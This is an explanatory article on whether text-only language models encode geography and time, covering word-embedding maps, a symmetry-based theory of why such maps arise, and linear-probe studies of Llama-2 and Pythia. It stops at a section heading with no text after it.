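# What text-only language models know about space and the physical world

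## What a text-only model is, and why its knowledge of the physical world is disputed

A language model is a computer program that continues written text. Engineers train the program instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the program predicts a large body of text well. A text-only model is a language model trained on text and code but no images, sound or sensor data.

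A text-only model's only contact with places, colours and falling objects is through what people have written about them. Its answers and internal states still carry information about all three. It can often name the country a small town is in, and researchers can calculate a city's rough latitude from the numbers the model computes while processing the city's name. Some linguists, computer scientists and philosophers consider this knowledge of the physical world, while others consider it a very large memory of which words go together. They disagree about both the evidence and what would count as evidence.

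### Next-token training, layers and activations

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the token which actually comes next becomes a little more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the quantity

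−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

the average surprise at each token given those before it. Nothing in the formula refers to the world. A model scores well by giving "Norway" a high probability after "Bergen is a city in", and the score is the same whether the prediction comes from a memorised phrase or from something like a map. The training objective therefore leaves the dispute open.

A language model turns its input into a prediction through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, revises it using the lists for earlier tokens, and passes it on. These lists are called activations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), has 61 layers that each work on 7,168 numbers per token, so a ten-token sentence produces about 4.4 million numbers. The numbers are unlabelled, and they depend on context. For example, the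 activations for "Paris" after "We drove across Texas to" differ from those after "We took the train from London to".

### Words and the company they keep

An older technique, the static embedding, gives each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever the context. An algorithm learns these lists from co-occurrence, or how often two words appear near each other, and gives similar lists to words with similar neighbours. "Bergen" and "Trondheim" may seldom share a sentence, but they get similar lists because both appear near "fjord", "Norwegian" and "ferry". The linguist J. R. Firth summarised the underlying idea in 1957: "you shall know a word by the company it keeps".

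GloVe, a widely used collection of word embeddings, has 300 numbers for each of 400,000 words, computed from 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) compares language models with several embeddings, including GloVe. These embeddings are crude. "Sharp" has the same numbers in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit", and Barenholtz represents a phrase by averaging the numbers for its words, which discards their order.

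Places in one region share vocabulary for language, culture and weather, and people from one century appear alongside the vocabulary of their era, so the words that occur together should carry some geography and history. Anything a static embedding can do requires no computation over the sentence it is given. Barenholtz therefore uses its performance as a baseline that a language model must beat before anyone needs a richer explanation than word association. Beating the baseline still doesn't prove a richer explanation, because a language model also learns word associations, from far more text and with context taken into account.

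### Two hypotheses about what training produces

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) give the usual statement of the dispute in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, where they contrast two hypotheses. The first is that a model trained on text learns a massive collection of correlations but has no coherent model of whatever produced the text. They associate this view with, among others, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, known for a thought experiment about an octopus that learns language by eavesdropping. The second is that pressure to compress its training data leads a model to learn a compact and coherent description of what the text is about, called a *world model*. Their leading precedent for the second hypothesis is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Other researchers found the state of the board in the network's activations.

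Geographic coordinates are an example of a compact description. Gurnee and Tegmark assembled 39,585 places from around the world. Storing the distance between every pair would take about 783 million numbers. Storing a latitude and longitude for each place takes only 79,170, and every distance can be calculated from them, including those no one has ever written down. A system that has limited capacity and must predict a great many sentences might therefore learn the shorter description. That outcome isn't guaranteed, because most pairs of places never appear in the same text, and next-token training doesn't reward a model for getting unmentioned distances right.

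The two hypotheses predict different results on new cases. Suppose a model's activations record only which country each place is in. A researcher takes thousands of places with known positions and fits a formula that converts activations into latitude. The formula can assign Norway's average latitude to the "in Norway" signal and Kenya's to the "in Kenya" signal, which puts every town at its country's average latitude. On a random sample of other towns, the results would look much like a map. But as Gurnee and Tegmark point out, the model in that case holds only country membership, and the geometry comes from the fitted formula.

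Now the researcher fits the formula without any Norwegian towns. The formula learns no value for the "in Norway" signal, so under the simplest version of the correlation hypothesis, its predictions for Norwegian towns should be little better than guesses. If the activations instead carry something like a coordinate, on a scale common to all countries, the formula should still work in Norway.

This contrast is less clear in real models. Norwegian towns share snow, ferries and long winters with Swedish and Finnish ones, so a formula fitted on those neighbours would place Norway in the north from word associations alone. Gurnee and Tegmark similarly accept that a hierarchy of features that ignores national borders could also pass the test. Success on a held-out country therefore rules out the crudest form of the correlation hypothesis but not richer ones. Barenholtz also requires a map to put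 places in the right order *within* a country, where shared vocabulary helps much less.

The hypotheses are probably best treated as two ends of a scale. Everything a text-only model learns, including any map it may have, comes from correlations in text. The open question is how far training has condensed those correlations into a form the model can also use to answer questions the text never addressed.

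Researchers use several kinds of evidence to study what a text-only model knows about the physical world. Decoding shows what information is present in the model's activations, usually with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations that predicts a quantity such as latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark, who used this method, caution that a successful probe does not imply that the model uses the information. Causal interventions show what the model uses. In these, a researcher changes an activation or an input and checks whether the output shifts as predicted. Behavioural tests show what the model can express in an answer, which may be less than a probe can find.

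### What training text contains

Few developers publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the training data for OLMo 2: web pages, academic papers, scientific preprints, mathematical web pages, mathematical proofs with code, Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and program code from GitHub. The OLMo 2 models trained on 4 to 6 trillion tokens of this mixture. For their training experiments in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) sorted text by subject into sixteen categories, including food, arts, biology, medicine, code and mathematics, with at least 50 billion tokens in each.

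A good deal of this bears on space and matter, in very different ways:

- Travel writing gives positions relative to one another, by road, river or hours on a train, and seldom in degrees.
- Encyclopedia articles and gazetteers give latitude and longitude outright, often in tables.
- Image captions, and the "alt text" that web authors attach to pictures for readers who cannot see them, describe scenes. Where the extraction software keeps them, the description stays in the corpus after the picture has gone.
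- Drawing code spells out geometry. A picture in the SVG format is a text file, and a circle in it has a centre, a radius and a fill colour, all written as characters.
- Physics textbooks state laws and work through examples, such as a dropped stone that falls 4.9 metres in its first second.

Because of this variety, a model can reach a correct answer by recall or by inference. A model that gives the correct latitude of Lyon may be repeating a figure from a table, while one that correctly places a village known only from hiking blogs must have combined several statements, none of which contained the answer. If the training corpus is not public, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the model recalled an answer or inferred it.

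### What writers leave out

Text is also a skewed sample of the world, because writers tend to leave out the obvious and mention the unusual. Recipe writers specify green or brown bananas because cooks would otherwise assume yellow ones, but hardly anybody writes "yellow banana". This tendency is called *reporting bias*, and it causes text to misrepresent how common things are.

A program that estimated the colour of bananas by counting the adjectives before the noun would overestimate how often they are green or brown, because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. More text of the same kind would not correct the error, because its writers would have the same habit. People also rarely write that a sofa is larger than a grape, or that a cup stays where it is when nobody touches it, yet such facts make up much of what a person learns about the physical world by living in it.

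Some texts do state obvious facts, however. Picture books for toddlers describe bananas as yellow, guides to ripening list the colours in order, paint manufacturers sell "banana yellow", and a programmer who draws a banana has to choose a fill colour. A model that only counted the adjectives next to "banana" would miss most of this evidence, but one that combines evidence across documents might not. Researchers therefore have to measure how much reporting bias limits what models learn, and there is no reason to expect the effect to be the same for colour, size and motion.

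### Which current models are text-only

Most leading models of late 2026 were trained on images as well as text. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes native multimodal pre-training, in which developers train a single model from scratch on a mixture of the two. Software turns each image into lists of numbers and places them among the text tokens, but the training score counts only the predictions of text. A model that produces only text may therefore have learned partly from images.

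A model that takes no image input may therefore still have been trained on images. For example, FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp* page reproduces a model card which notes that the July version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash ignores the multimodal elements in the input on two benchmarks. This establishes what input the model accepts, but not what it was trained on. That information has to come from the developer's own account of the data.

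The original DeepSeek-V4 models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, are fairly clearly text-only. Their training corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens consists of mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories", with no mention of images, and DeepSeek-AI says it is still working on multimodal capabilities. Their successors are not text-only. In August 2026, the company released a vision model built on V4-Flash, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published the next month, describes a model that received images from the start of language-model pre-training, with one token in eight drawn from multimodal data. Where a document existed in both forms, the developers replaced the text-only copy with the illustrated one. Results for "DeepSeek V4" are therefore of little use as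 evidence about text-only models unless the exact version is known.

*GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes pre-training data from web pages, code, books and papers, with no mention of images. The multimodal model in the family has a separate report, *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026) covers a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, and the sources it lists (web text, code, mathematics, legal and specialist material, instruction-like data) are all text. Both models are classified as text-only because their reports list no image data, which is weaker evidence than a statement that the developers used no images.

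Olmo 3 is the clearest recent example of a text-only model because its training data are open to inspection. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), 805 billion tokens, 13.6 per cent of the main training mixture, come from academic PDFs that olmOCR converted to plain text. Although olmOCR read images of the pages, Olmo 3 received only the resulting text, so it still meets the definition. Kimi K3, another large model with downloadable weights, does not meet it. The model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page describes it as "native multimodal".

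Text written by other models is a subtler problem, because some of those models were trained on images. When someone posts a chatbot's description of a photograph, the next web crawl collects it as ordinary text. Developers filter out some model-written text, but their aims vary. DeepSeek-AI removed mass-produced and templated pages from the V4 corpus, which would not catch a single posted description. For V4.1 it removed the output of "less capable models", a rule that allows the output of strong ones. The GLM-5 Team excluded AI-generated text from its mathematics and science data but added synthetic material at a later stage of training. It also used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which both accept images, to help select practice problems, though selecting a problem passes on far less information from those models than having them write the text would.

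A model trained on text written by image-trained models is still text-only, and human descriptions also began with people looking at things. But image-trained models, when asked, describe pictures exhaustively, including details people usually leave out, such as bananas being yellow. Their output could therefore restore some of what reporting bias removes, and a good score from a 2026 model would then be weaker evidence of what human writing contains. Llama-2 and Pythia, the text-only model families that Gurnee and Tegmark studied, date from 2023, before chatbots that accept images were in wide use. They are much weaker than the models of 2026 but better suited to testing what human writing contains.

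## How word statistics can carry a map

Researchers extracted rough maps from text years before large language models existed. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together". They used 50 of the largest US cities and samples of 3 to 5 million words each from three mid-1990s newspapers.

Samples of that size are too small for simply counting how often two cities appear together, since Memphis and Nashville may never share a paragraph. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore used latent semantic analysis (LSA), which starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses it to 300 numbers per word. As with other static embeddings, cities that appear among similar words get similar numbers. They then calculated the similarity of every pair of cities and used multidimensional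 scaling to arrange the 50 cities on a plane, with similar ones close together. They used the cities' actual coordinates only at the end, to compare this arrangement with the real map.

The table gives the correlations between estimated and true positions, where 1 is perfect. The last column gives a score for the whole map, allowing for a single rotation, shift and change of scale.

| Source of the estimate | Longitude | Latitude | Whole map |
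|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| New York Times | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Los Angeles Times | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Direct counts from web text | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average of 28 students' maps | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

These maps are poor, and even the best newspaper's map accounts for only about 28 per cent of the variation in position (0.53 squared). The students, undergraduates in Memphis who marked the cities on a sheet without borders, did much better on longitude and latitude separately, but their lead on the whole-map score was not statistically significant.

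Louwerse and Zwaan also tested whether Memphis and Nashville might look alike only because newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so that "Tennessee" follows both. For the web-text row, they repeated the analysis with direct co-occurrence counts from a trillion words of web text, counting two cities only when they appeared within five words of each other. The layout was still detectable, but the result was no better than with the newspaper samples, even though the corpus was about 250,000 times larger. This suggests that shared context carries more information than direct mentions.

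The method gives only relative positions. A map and its mirror image fit the similarities equally well, so nothing in the result distinguishes north from south.

### Predicting coordinates from word vectors

Later researchers supplied the missing orientation by fitting a formula to places with known coordinates and testing it on other places. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) used static embeddings from Word2Vec, an algorithm that learns a word's numbers by predicting which words occur near it. The embeddings were trained on 100 billion words of news and covered 260 countries and 1,645 cities. They fitted a regression on 60 per cent of the places and held back 20 per cent for the final test.

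Distances calculated from the predicted coordinates correlated with true distances at 0.88 for cities and 0.49 for countries. The raw similarity of two places' vectors correlated more weakly with distance, at −0.45 and −0.36 (negative because similarity falls as distance grows). The fitted formula therefore recovered geographic information that other kinds of similarity obscure. Predictions were probably better for cities because the places used for fitting usually include other cities in the same country as a held-out city, whereas a held-out country is new.

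In the same study, Gupta and colleagues also used word statistics to predict countries' telephone calling codes. This worked well because the codes follow geography; those beginning with 2, for example, are mostly African. The predictions failed for the ISO standard's numeric country codes, which run roughly in alphabetical order, because the way people write about a country varies with its region but not with its ISO number.

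Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, fitted a linear map from word vectors to positions on a globe, using 124 cities spread evenly over the world, and tested it on 316 others. Random placement gives a mean error of 10,007 km. Standard Word2Vec vectors reduced this to 1,985 km at best, an extension of Word2Vec called FastText to 1,686 km, and LSA vectors from Wikipedia to 1,437 km, about the distance from London to Rome. An error of that size puts most cities on the right continent but often in the wrong country. The LSA map also partly preserved local structure, since about four of the ten cities nearest to a given city on the map were among its ten true neighbours.

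### From counts to waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such maps appear at all. Their argument starts from a large table, or matrix, with one row and one column for every word. The entry for words i and j is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur near each other and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if words fell independently. The entry is 0 for a pair that co-occurs at the chance rate, positive for a pair that co-occurs more often, and always between −2 and 2. Because the formula compares each pair with its own chance rate, a famous city does not score highly with everything merely because writers mention it a lot.

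Word2Vec training gives each word a vector. Multiplying two words' vectors number by number and adding up the results gives approximately their entry in M. The match cannot be exact when there are fewer dimensions than words, and the best approximation comes from the matrix's *eigenvectors*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplying by the matrix only scales. The scaling factor is its *eigenvalue*. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues account for most of the matrix, so a 300-dimensional embedding keeps the 300 with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

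The next step is an assumption about how people write, which Karkada and colleagues call *translation symmetry*:

P_ij = P_i P_j · C(distance between i and j).

The function C is the same for every pair. Any two towns 50 km apart co-occur more often than chance by the same factor, wherever they are. "Distance" can also mean time, such as the time between two months or two years.

If co-occurrence depends only on the distance between items, the matrix's eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves over position. Shifting such a wave gives a mixture of the original sine and cosine, so a matrix that acts the same way at every position can only rescale it. Karkada and colleagues prove this for evenly spaced items on a loop, such as the months, and for grids that wrap around at the edges. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, they derive similar waves with slightly different wavelengths,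 assuming co-occurrence decays exponentially with distance.

### Four towns around a lake

In an invented example, four towns, North, East, South and West, are evenly spaced around a lake. Each town has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each of its two neighbours and 0.2 with the town opposite. By the formula above, neighbouring towns co-occur about 1.67 times as often as expected by chance, and opposite towns about 1.22 times as often.

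| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| East | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| South | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| West | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

This matrix has four eigenvectors:

| Pattern (North, East, South, West) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.8 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0.8 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.2 |

We can check the second pattern by multiplying it by North's row, which gives 1×1 + 0.5×0 + 0.2×(−1) + 0.5×0 = 0.8. This is 0.8 times North's value of 1. The other rows work the same way.

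The pattern with eigenvalue 2.2 has the same value for every town, so it contains no information about position. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8 are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle around the lake. If we normalise these two patterns, scale them by the square root of 0.8 and use them as coordinates, North is at (0.63, 0), East at (0, 0.63), South at (−0.63, 0) and West at (0, −0.63). These are the corners of a square, in the right order, although the only input was a table of word pairs. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation or reflection of the square fits just as well, the same ambiguity that Louwerse and Zwaan met.

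The last pattern alternates from town to town. It is the fastest wave that four points can carry, and it has the smallest eigenvalue.

### Layout from slow waves, resolution from fast ones

The same ranking holds for larger sets. When co-occurrence decays exponentially with distance, the eigenvalue of a wave with frequency k is 2σ/(1 + σ²k²), where σ is the decay length. The eigenvalue shrinks as k grows, so the strongest components of an embedding are the lowest-frequency waves, which separate north from south or early from late. The weaker components add detail.

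A linear probe can turn these waves into coordinates. Latitude increases steadily from south to north, which no single wave does, but a sum of waves can approximate a steady increase, and each faster wave improves the approximation. Karkada and colleagues prove a limit on the error that remains when the probe uses the r strongest components in D dimensions (1 for a timeline, 2 for a map):

ε² ≤ (6/π²) / [(r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2].

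Here ε² is the squared error as a share of the variation in position. It equals 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for. V is 2 for a timeline and π for a map. For large r, the limit falls in proportion to r^(−1/D). Doubling the number of components halves the limit on a timeline, but halving it on a map takes four times as many components. On an ideal map, 100 components guarantee an R² of about 0.88, and 400 guarantee about 0.94.

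That guarantee applies only to the best possible probe on a noiseless, evenly spaced grid, so it can't be used to predict accuracy on held-out towns. Karkada and colleagues tested the rate on the years 1900 to 2020, using embeddings they computed from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. The error fell as predicted on the years used for fitting. On the other years, it rose sharply as the number of components approached the number of examples used for fitting, a common form of overfitting that a standard correction removed. For maps, only the proof supports the rate. In Konkol and colleagues' experiments, LSA vectors improved quickly up to 300 dimensions, slightly from 300 to 600, and not noticeably beyond that. These diminishing returns fit the theory, but noise in the counts would also produce them.

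### Why the months survive the loss of their own data

The derivation so far suggests that the circle of months comes from how often months appear together, so deleting that evidence should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test of this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur. In practice, they set every month–month entry in the matrix to the chance level and left the other entries unchanged. They then used the edited matrix to compute 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

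The months still formed a circle in the right order. The axes for the plot were chosen without "May" because the word is also a verb. The similarities between the month vectors also came close to the original month–month statistics, which were not used in the calculation.

The explanation is that many other words depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose each word i has a season t_i in which it is most common, so that its probability at time t is

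P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − t_i)],

where g is a bump that peaks at zero. Suppose also that, once the time of year is fixed, words occur independently of one another. Averaging over the year then gives a co-occurrence rate that depends only on the gap between two words' seasons. Translation symmetry is now a consequence of a hidden variable, the time of year, and no longer a separate assumption about months.

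In this model, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the month pairs changes 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries, too few to disturb patterns that thousands of other words support. Compression also matters, because an embedding with 1,000 dimensions has to keep the broad patterns, which fill the gaps left by the deleted entries. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could store the edited matrix exactly, including the gaps.

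A smaller experiment supports this account. Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings from the 12 months and only 10 strongly seasonal words, again without the month–month data, and recovered the correct order of the months. They did not recover it when they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words.

They expect the same argument to hold for geography, where the hidden variable would be the place a text is about, and words such as "fjord" or "monsoon" would serve the same purpose as "ski". They did not test this by deleting place pairs. But the argument does fit Louwerse and Zwaan's finding that shared context in small newspaper samples yielded a layout of the cities even when many of them were rarely mentioned together.

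### Where real places break the symmetry

The assumption is strict, and Karkada and colleagues measured it directly only for time. Co-occurrence between months closely follows the predicted curve, with little variation from month to month. Years also fit well, with visible kinks at the two World Wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years have unusual co-occurrence patterns.

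The evidence for places is indirect. Karkada and colleagues built a matrix for the 48 contiguous US states whose entries decay with distance, and chose its two parameters by eye. They then compared its leading patterns with those in their Wikipedia embeddings and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small text-only model from Google. When mapped, the patterns look alike, changing gradually across the country. However, they report that the predicted patterns hardly change with the parameters, so many rules for how co-occurrence declines with distance would match about as well. The comparison supports the claim that nearby states co-occur with similar words, but it is weak evidence on whether the decline is the same everywhere. The models' similarities between states also contain signals unrelated to geography. In Gemma, the strongest pattern separated states with two-token names, such as West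 Virginia, from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues left it out.

Language and national borders are the clearest reasons to expect the symmetry to fail for places. In the Word2Vec vectors that Gupta and colleagues used, German cities were much farther from Spanish cities than in reality, while cities within each country were slightly too close together. Mexican cities were too close to Spanish ones.

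A language border distorts distances in the lake example. Suppose North and East speak one language and South and West another, with entries of 0.7 between neighbours who share a language and 0.3 between neighbours who do not. The equal pair of eigenvalues splits into 1.2 and 0.4, and the square becomes a rectangle in which neighbours across the border are 1.7 times as far apart as neighbours on the same side. The order around the lake stays the same. A probe fitted on known coordinates can correct the distances by giving more weight to the short axis, which may be why the Spanish–German distortion disappeared from Gupta and colleagues' predicted coordinates.

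Even after fitting, their formula put Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near the Seychelles and Mauritius, and moved Panama and Nicaragua towards South America. Reweighting the axes cannot help when the vectors already place a Pacific island among other tropical islands. The map also lacks detail within countries, where Barenholtz found that static embeddings barely order places.

The formula for M already adjusts for how often writers mention a place, and Konkol and colleagues found no clear relation between a city's frequency in Wikipedia and its error. Their largest errors were for cities with more famous namesakes. The vector for Kobe mostly reflects the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and mentions of the German chancellor distort the vector for Bismarck, North Dakota.

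Fame can still matter because it affects which other places a place is mentioned with. A financial centre appears with other financial centres, however far away they are. Uneven coverage also causes problems, because rates estimated from few mentions are noisy. Decoupes and Guille, in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, note that Common Crawl, a widely used collection of web pages, over-represents urban, prosperous and English-speaking areas. More local text does not guarantee a better map either. Louwerse and Zwaan found that the Los Angeles Times gave larger errors for western cities than the two New York papers did.

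### Why both hypotheses can claim the theory

This derivation is compatible with the view that text-only models learn only correlations, because the map follows from counts of word pairs alone. Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, argue on related grounds that geographical maps do not strictly require spatial computation.

The derivation fits the world-model hypothesis equally well. Compressing the counts produces a few strong components that represent the hidden variable behind the counts, such as season or location. These components restore relations that are no longer in the data, as in the test with the months. Under Gurnee and Tegmark's second hypothesis, a compact description should do exactly this. Karkada and colleagues describe "a form of perceptual grounding", meaning that the model's internal arrangement of hues, for instance, matches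 the colour wheel people perceive.

The theory explains where the geometry comes from, and the two hypotheses differ mainly over what a model does with it. Pair counts alone should let a probe read coordinates from a language model's activations with some success, so that success is weak evidence for either hypothesis.

The proofs also cover only word embeddings. Gemma's activations have similar shapes, but they depend on context in a way that no table of word pairs can reproduce. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the word "May" alone, its activations were off the circle of months in every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", this distortion faded from layer to layer. The researchers don't yet have a theory of how this happens.

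## Reading maps and timelines from a model's activations

If word statistics contain a map, a probe should be able to read one from a language model's activations. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark tested this on far more places than earlier studies had covered, and they did the same for dates. They used nine text-only models, three from the Llama-2 family with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B) and six smaller ones from the Pythia family.

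### Six lists of names and a linear formula

The data are six lists, three of places and three of things with a date. The world list contains cities, lakes, buildings and other places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The US list adds counties, postcodes and colleges, and the New York City list has schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The first dated list contains historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the second contains songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020, and the third contains New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020.

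Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model and saved the activations at the name's last token, where the model has processed the whole name. About a quarter of the world place names ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", so a probe at the last token would have read just "Iowa". To avoid this, they rewrote these names in the form "Iowa's Dallas County".

For n names and a layer with d numbers per token, the activations form a table A with n rows and d columns. The true positions form a table Y with n rows and two columns, latitude and longitude, or a single column for a date. The probe is a table of weights W, which a method called ridge regression chooses:

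Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. Llama-2-70B has 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, so its probe has 8,192 weights for latitude alone, enough to fit many chance patterns in the data if the penalty didn't limit this. The procedure chooses the λ that gives the best predictions for names left out of the fit. The predicted position of a new name is its activations multiplied by Ŵ. Fitting and using the probe doesn't change the language model.

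All scores come from names that played no part in fitting the probe. Songs by one artist stay on the same side of the split, as do buildings in one New York complex, so that a probe cannot score well by recognising the artist or the complex. The main score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is a true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values.

Measuring error in kilometres can mislead, because a 500 km error is serious on the US East Coast but small in Siberia. They therefore also report a *proximity error*. For each place, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is. A perfect probe scores 0 and random predictions score 0.5.

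### What the accuracy figures mean

The table gives R² for probes 60 per cent of the way through the layers. The last column is a baseline from *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) that uses no language model. Its only input is the spelling of each name, cut into pieces of two to four characters.

| Dataset | Items | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.61 |
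| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.16 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.45 |

A probe can have an R² near 0.9 and still make large errors. Barenholtz reran the Llama-2-7B probes and got almost the same scores (0.87 for places and 0.78 for historical figures), but half the predictions for historical figures were off by more than 95 years. On about 6,000 of the places, the median error was roughly 760 km, enough to put many towns in a neighbouring country.

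Spelling does surprisingly well because names contain many clues. A reader who has never heard of a town ending in "-grad" will still guess eastern Europe, and "Iowa's Dallas County" includes the state. Garg therefore calculates how much of the variation that spelling leaves unexplained is accounted for by a probe. For world places and Llama-2-70B, that is (0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77 per cent. It is 75 per cent for US places and 86 per cent for songs, films and books, but only 58 per cent for historical figures and 54 per cent for headlines. A better use of spelling could raise the baseline and lower these shares, though probably not enough to account for the world map that the probe recovers.

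For New York, however, Llama-2-70B's 0.359 is within the margin of error of the spelling baseline, and the 7B model falls below the baseline. Gurnee and Tegmark had noticed that the largest model did best, in relative terms, on New York, and suggested that big enough models might eventually form maps of individual cities. But Garg points out that the same improvement could come from better use of the borough names and numbers in the strings.

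The probes above are linear. Replacing them with small neural networks of 256 units barely helped. The world score for Llama-2-70B rose from 0.911 to 0.926, while the New York score fell. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the model stores position linearly, or at least that a linear probe can recover it. In *More than Correlation*, however, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) found that nonlinear probes consistently beat linear ones on two smaller text-only models, DeBERTa-v2 and especially GPT-Neo. Model size may not be the reason, because their set-up also differed. They averaged the activations over every token of a prompt asking for the coordinates.

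In the Llama-2 and Pythia models, accuracy rises smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levels off. The early layers seem to recognise what a name refers to. The effects of changing the input also suggest this. Scores fell when a name was written in capitals, which disrupts how the model pieces it together from tokens, and when ten random tokens were placed before it. Asking explicitly for the latitude and longitude made almost no difference. For headlines, scores improved when Gurnee and Tegmark added a full stop and read the activations there, which suggests that the model forms a summary of a sentence at its final punctuation mark.

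### Testing for country labels

The main objection, which Gurnee and Tegmark raised themselves, is that a probe could build its map out of nothing but country labels.

Such a probe would score very well. Barenholtz predicted each place's coordinates from the average position of its true country and reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any probe in the table. A high R² on a random sample of places therefore doesn't show whether the activations contain a map or only country labels.

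Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also fitted probes with one group held out, then tested them on that group. The table gives the proximity error for Llama-2-70B, averaged over the held-out groups.

| Dataset | Group left out | Group included | Group left out of fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
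| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error on world places more than doubles but stays far below the 0.5 of random predictions. Maps of the results show that the probe usually puts a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the other data, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. That seems fair, since labels for regions that cross borders could also produce this result. The New York probes do only slightly better than chance on a missing borough, which fits the spelling result.

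They also tested whether one probe works for different kinds of place. If the model stored the latitudes of cities and lakes in unrelated ways, a probe fitted without lakes would fail on them. Leaving out a type of place raised the error only from 0.113 to 0.147. On the entertainment list, leaving out a type raised the error more, from 0.159 to 0.271, but the predicted order of release dates remained good because the probe had mostly shifted the whole omitted type too early or too late.

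As a further check, the researchers reduced the number of weights in the probes by compressing the activations to their few strongest components, the directions in which the names differ most. With a small number of components, the probes put places and dates in roughly the right order, but they needed many more to give accurate values. This again suggests that the layout is present in the model and that the probe has to learn how to convert it into coordinates and dates. The very strongest components mostly separated types of item, such as cities from buildings.

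The held-out test is easier for dates than for places, which may be why it appears to barely lower their scores. A missing century usually has known centuries on both sides, so the probe only has to fill a gap. Barenholtz held out larger blocks, a fifth of the historical figures at a time, in order of death. R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.70 to 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B. Holding out a continent made the scores for places negative, which means that predicting the same average position for every place would have been more accurate.

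These failures weaken the case for a map on a single worldwide scale, but they do not rule one out, because the model's map may be curved. Karkada and colleagues report that geographic maps in language models take the form of curved sheets. A linear probe fitted to one part of a curved sheet continues in a straight line beyond it, so it gives wrong readings on the rest, even if the sheet is perfectly regular.

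### A flat map, a globe or a loop

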